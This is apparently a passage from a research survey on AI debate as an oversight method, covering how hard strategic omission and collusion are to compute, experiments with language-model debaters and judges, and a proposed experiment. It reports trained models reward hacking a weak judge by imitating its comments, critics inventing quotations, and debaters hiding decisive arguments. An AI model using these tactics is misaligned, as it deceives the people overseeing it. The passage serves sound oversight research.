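Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true things to say.

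### Whether a difficult search protects the judge

A player with n private arguments has 2ⁿ possible selections on each turn. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues proved in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* that choosing among them is NP-complete for arguments built from rules. Maher (2016) proved the same for abstract graphs under the grounded semantics in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, and compared ordinary play with two kinds of cheating.

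| Task under the grounded semantics | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a selection that restores the desired verdict on this turn | NP-complete |
| Collude with the other player so that a chosen side wins through apparently normal moves | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| After learning the other side's private arguments, find a strategy that beats every reply | PSPACE-complete |

Colluding players have to find a sequence of moves that leaves the designated loser with no move. A player who has spied on the other side has to plan for every possible reply to each of its moves until the game ends.

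Maher argues that this difficulty can discourage corruption, an idea that comes from research on manipulating elections. Cheating is harder than playing normally, provided that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct. Under the stable semantics, this protection disappears if the player wants its claim to be in every extension, or in at least one, because finding a successful collusion is then no harder than finding a normal move is for one of the two players.

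The protection matters because an auditor cannot always detect collusion using outside rules. In the murder case, a bribed prosecutor could leave out the fact that only the suspect was near the scene. The suspect would then have no reason to give the alibi, and the lie about the stolen card would stand. Governatori and colleagues describe games in which a player has two reasonable moves, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. A rule against the losing move would also forbid honest players from choosing it. Since an honest player might choose either move, an auditor cannot tell a deliberate loss from bad luck.

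The main objection is that these results describe the worst case. Governatori and colleagues concede that real problems may be much easier and call for experiments. A player with ten private arguments has only 1,024 selections to try. For larger numbers, SAT solvers may help, as they did with many of the NP-complete enforcement problems. An honest opponent may also face an equally hard search for the arguments that would expose an omission.

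The most obvious omissions require no search. By the parity rule, an argument whose paths to C all have odd length can never help C, so the team can safely hide it without knowing what anyone else will say. The second crash, for example, has only an odd path to C, so the team can leave it out without planning ahead. If all of an argument's paths to C have even length, it can never hurt C, and the team can safely reveal it. Under the grounded semantics, choosing a selection for one turn can be hard only if some of the team's arguments have both odd and even paths to C.

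## What experiments with language models show

In experiments on AI debate, researchers usually know the right answer and can count how often the judge finds it. Some limit the judge by hiding evidence, such as the story that a question is about. Others show the judge the whole problem, so that it lacks only the arguments nobody has made, but pick a problem that it can't reliably solve alone.

### Judging a story from quotations

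In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. For comparison, the researchers ran *consultancies*, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

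Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although debates revealed less of the story on average (only 3.5%, compared with 5.8% for consultancies). In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest expert. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed important evidence, much as an opponent of release might fail to raise E.

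When GPT-4 argued instead of people, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated its quotations.

Two larger studies followed in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and others found debate between language models helped more when the passage was hidden from the judge than when the judge could read it. So some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from testing arguments. Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

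In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used stories hidden from the judge, with debaters trained to win. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

### When the judge can see the whole task

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. A critic, the same model in another role, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The proposer always argued for an answer it had chosen itself, unlike the consultants in the story experiment.

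The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approves everything could score well on plain accuracy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
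| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The second and third rows are consistent with no effect. The gain in the first row shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, unlike in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic but only 16–31% of those reached with one. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether these differences explain the results or are merely correlated with the models' general ability.

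Further rounds had little effect. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases as judges who also saw the rebuttals, and scored about as well.

### Using the verdicts for training

Rebuttals can matter more when the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model learned to solve the problems. In the debate version, it also learned to criticize its own solutions.

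Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. It inserted text that imitated the judge's comments, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

Adding a rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Adding the solver's rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

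The protocol needed a word limit on critiques because critics without one wrote at length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a parallel study by Wells and others in which solutions improved but critics learned to mislead the judge.

The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. The critic could succeed even when it was, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Similarly, an argument can be labelled out even though its conclusion is true.

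Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by generating many responses and keeping the best. Kenton and colleagues report that critiques improved accuracy in this experiment, but that selecting more persuasive critiques added little further improvement.

Debate may help a judge less when the judge has learned how debaters choose evidence. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports an experiment with small image classifiers that extends the digit-guessing game of Irving and colleagues. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, a fully optimized debater named the right class 5 to 23 percentage points more often than a fully optimized consultant. When the judge had trained on the evidence that each method produces, and saw the claimed answer, this advantage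 disappeared. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94%, debates with two turns 93–94%, and debates with four turns 88–89%.

### Recovering the graph from the text

A debate judge has to work out which arguments attack which. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the text of debates without the argument graph and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with those of the QuAD semantics, which computes a number for each argument from its attackers and supporters.

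A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. On 19 short online debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples. On the longer jury debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the average rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

The order of the arguments also mattered. For Llama 3 70B, shuffling the arguments within each short debate, without changing its graph, lowered the best correlation from 0.45 to 0.34. The model must have relied partly on the flow of the conversation.

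These four models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. A model can also disagree with QuAD without being mistaken. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same starting strength, but a model may reasonably rank an argument low because it is implausible.

The models did somewhat better at listing the attacks and supports. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented links, they averaged 0.71 for the short debates and 0.59 for the play when given worked examples.

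Even a few missed attacks can change a verdict. Suppose a model reads all six arguments about the program but has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the five attacks. C should be out, but there is about a 16% chance that it will be in on the model's graph. On *Twelve Angry Men*, the models found 63% of the links on average after one worked example. If a model found each attack on the program's graph with that probability, the chance of C wrongly being in would rise to about 40%.

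Many systems use another language model to check the finished graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in this role on 112 graphs that people had built from short texts. It found at least 96% of the planted errors, such as missing fields or circular support, but it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). Its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs varied across three identical requests.

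Some of the reviewer's false objections came from mistaking an exception, which blocks an argument, for a support. The same mistake in a graph could turn an attack into a support. An ordinary program finds all the planted types of error in about a millisecond and never flags a graph that satisfies its rules. Neither the reviewer's check nor the program's establishes that the graph matches the text. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, so the reviewer's error rate could differ on larger ones.

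### Letting the graph decide

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* tests two ways of using such graphs. The first predicts the outcome of a debate, such as which side wins a court case or gains more support from an audience. For each speaker, a language model writes an argument for or against the predicted outcome. It then writes two more arguments on each speaker's behalf, one supporting and one attacking arguments from the first set. Models estimate each argument's starting strength and how well each link holds.

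The method combines these numbers with the DF-QuAD semantics. If an argument has only attackers and every link has full weight, its final strength is its starting strength multiplied by 1 − s for each attacker of strength s. Supporters raise the strength in a similar way. The table applies this method to the dispute over the program, with every argument given a starting strength of 0.5.

| Arguments raised so far | Strength of C | Grounded label of C |
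|---|---|---|
| C | 0.500 | in |
| C, B | 0.250 | out |
| C, B, D | 0.375 | in |
| C, B, D, E | 0.313 | out |

E reverses the grounded verdict but lowers C's strength by only about 0.06. The method predicts "yes" at a strength of 0.5 or above, so B alone is enough to reject C, and D can't restore it. Whether a distant missing argument matters therefore depends heavily on the semantics.

The graph method was right in 78.4% of 2,186 predictions. A language model that read the debate directly scored 74.4%, and a specialized decision model scored 77.0%. The graph method takes its starting strength for the outcome from that decision model. With a neutral starting strength, it scored only 74.8%, so the graph by itself added little. When the decision model was already at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. These scores measure how well the method predicts what courts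 and audiences decide, which may differ from what is true.

The second method checks facts against retrieved documents. Each passage is an argument. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The accepted passages are those in the grounded extension. The language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and the accepted set. The table gives accuracy on three sets of questions, with ten passages per question.

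| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| With the graph, always | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| With the graph, only if it rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

The graph often contributed nothing, because the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the question set. The researchers introduced the rule in the last row after noticing this in the same data, so its small gains need testing on new questions. On CONFACT, giving the model the accepted set without the credibility scores lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%.

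### How often another round changes the verdict

The most direct figures on changing verdicts come from panels of models that read one another's opinions, rather than from two opposed debaters. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' latest verdicts and part of their reasoning.

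| Round | Individual verdicts changed | Panels in full agreement | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 92.4% |

New arguments explain little of the change in the first round. When Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them anything from the others, they changed about as many verdicts as when they saw the others' responses, and agreement rose 80% as much. When Shu showed them random verdicts with empty justifications, 90% of the changes were toward the random majority.

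Agreement among the judges also made their mistakes harder to spot. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the judges disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

The table covers 291 of the original 600 programs, because Shu dropped every program on which a judge gave an unreadable answer. The judges had disagreed much more often on the dropped programs, so verdicts on hard cases may be less settled than those in the table.

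*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) studies models that debate whether a document is relevant to a search. It reports that the models still agreed after the second round in 96% of 651 cases where they had agreed after the first. In cases that were still unclear after two rounds, further debate tended to end with the models wrongly agreeing that the document was irrelevant.

### Rules for ending a debate

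In the experiment on stories, the judges decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

Automated systems often stop when all the models agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Debate to Decision* with three models and 4,158 multiple-choice questions. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and after three rounds of discussion they agreed on a wrong answer to 469 (24%) of these.

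An alternative method averages the probabilities that language models give each answer. It uses questions with known answers to find a cutoff that would keep the correct answer 95% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose average is above the cutoff. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The method flagged 82% of the cases that ended in wrong agreement, but also 32% of those that ended in correct agreement. Simple thresholds on the models' confidence did about as well. The 95% guarantee holds on average, for questions like those used to set the cutoff, and only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that it does not cover a system that stops as soon as one answer remains.

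Other rules are based on the probabilities during the debate. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a system for extracting information from text, stops if one candidate is very likely to be the best or if the probabilities have almost stopped changing. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a statistical test used to decide when to end clinical trials. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model both to end the debate and to choose the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 35.8% of a set of mathematics problems. When the trained model only chose the answer, after a debate of fixed length, the score was 28.0%. When it only decided when to stop, the score was 29.4% if a majority vote chose the answer and 33.6% if another model did.

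All these rules track the judges' opinions, which can settle while the verdict could still change. Suppose the judge has heard C, B and D, and the debaters spend two more rounds repeating B and D. This is realistic, since 35% of the material that GPT-4 quoted in the story debates was repetition. The judge keeps accepting C, so a rule that waits for opinions to settle ends the debate. But E would still reverse the verdict, so the verdict is not stable in the formal sense. Conversely, a judge can give different answers about a claim whose status nothing could change.

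### An experiment on known graphs

No one seems to have published measurements yet of how often a model's verdict changes as it is shown more of an argument graph that the researchers know in full. When the full graph is unknown, a low rate of change is hard to interpret. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, 1–6% of verdicts differed, which could mean that the rebuttals contained nothing decisive or that the judges ignored decisive points.

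The dispute over the program illustrates what a judge should do. If each argument comes after the one it attacks, the five arguments that follow C can arrive in ten orders. Across these orders, C's grounded label should change after 30 of the 50 additions, or 60%.

An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Write fictional cases with a complete list of arguments and attacks, and have people confirm that each attack works as intended. A program can then compute the correct label for any explored part.
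2. Show a model the arguments one at a time, in several orders, and record its verdict after each.
3. Repeat some requests without adding anything, to measure how often the verdict changes by itself.
4. Include repetitions and arguments with no path to the claim, which should never change the verdict.
5. Apply each stopping rule to the recorded verdicts, and check whether the verdict at that point matches the label on the whole graph and whether any remaining argument could change it.

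The results would fall into four groups:

| | The model changes its verdict | The model keeps its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label changes | it recognizes a decisive argument | it misses a decisive argument |
| The correct label stays the same | it reacts to something irrelevant | it rightly ignores the addition |

A single rate of change would mix the two groups in the left column. The model's verdict after each step also has to match the correct label, because a model that starts out wrong can change its verdict at the right moments and still be wrong after every step.

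In a second version, two models would choose which arguments to reveal. Researchers could then count how often the debate ends with a decisive argument unused and check whether the debater that needed it had access to it. Giving some debaters the whole list of arguments and others only part of it would distinguish failing to find an argument from choosing to leave it out.
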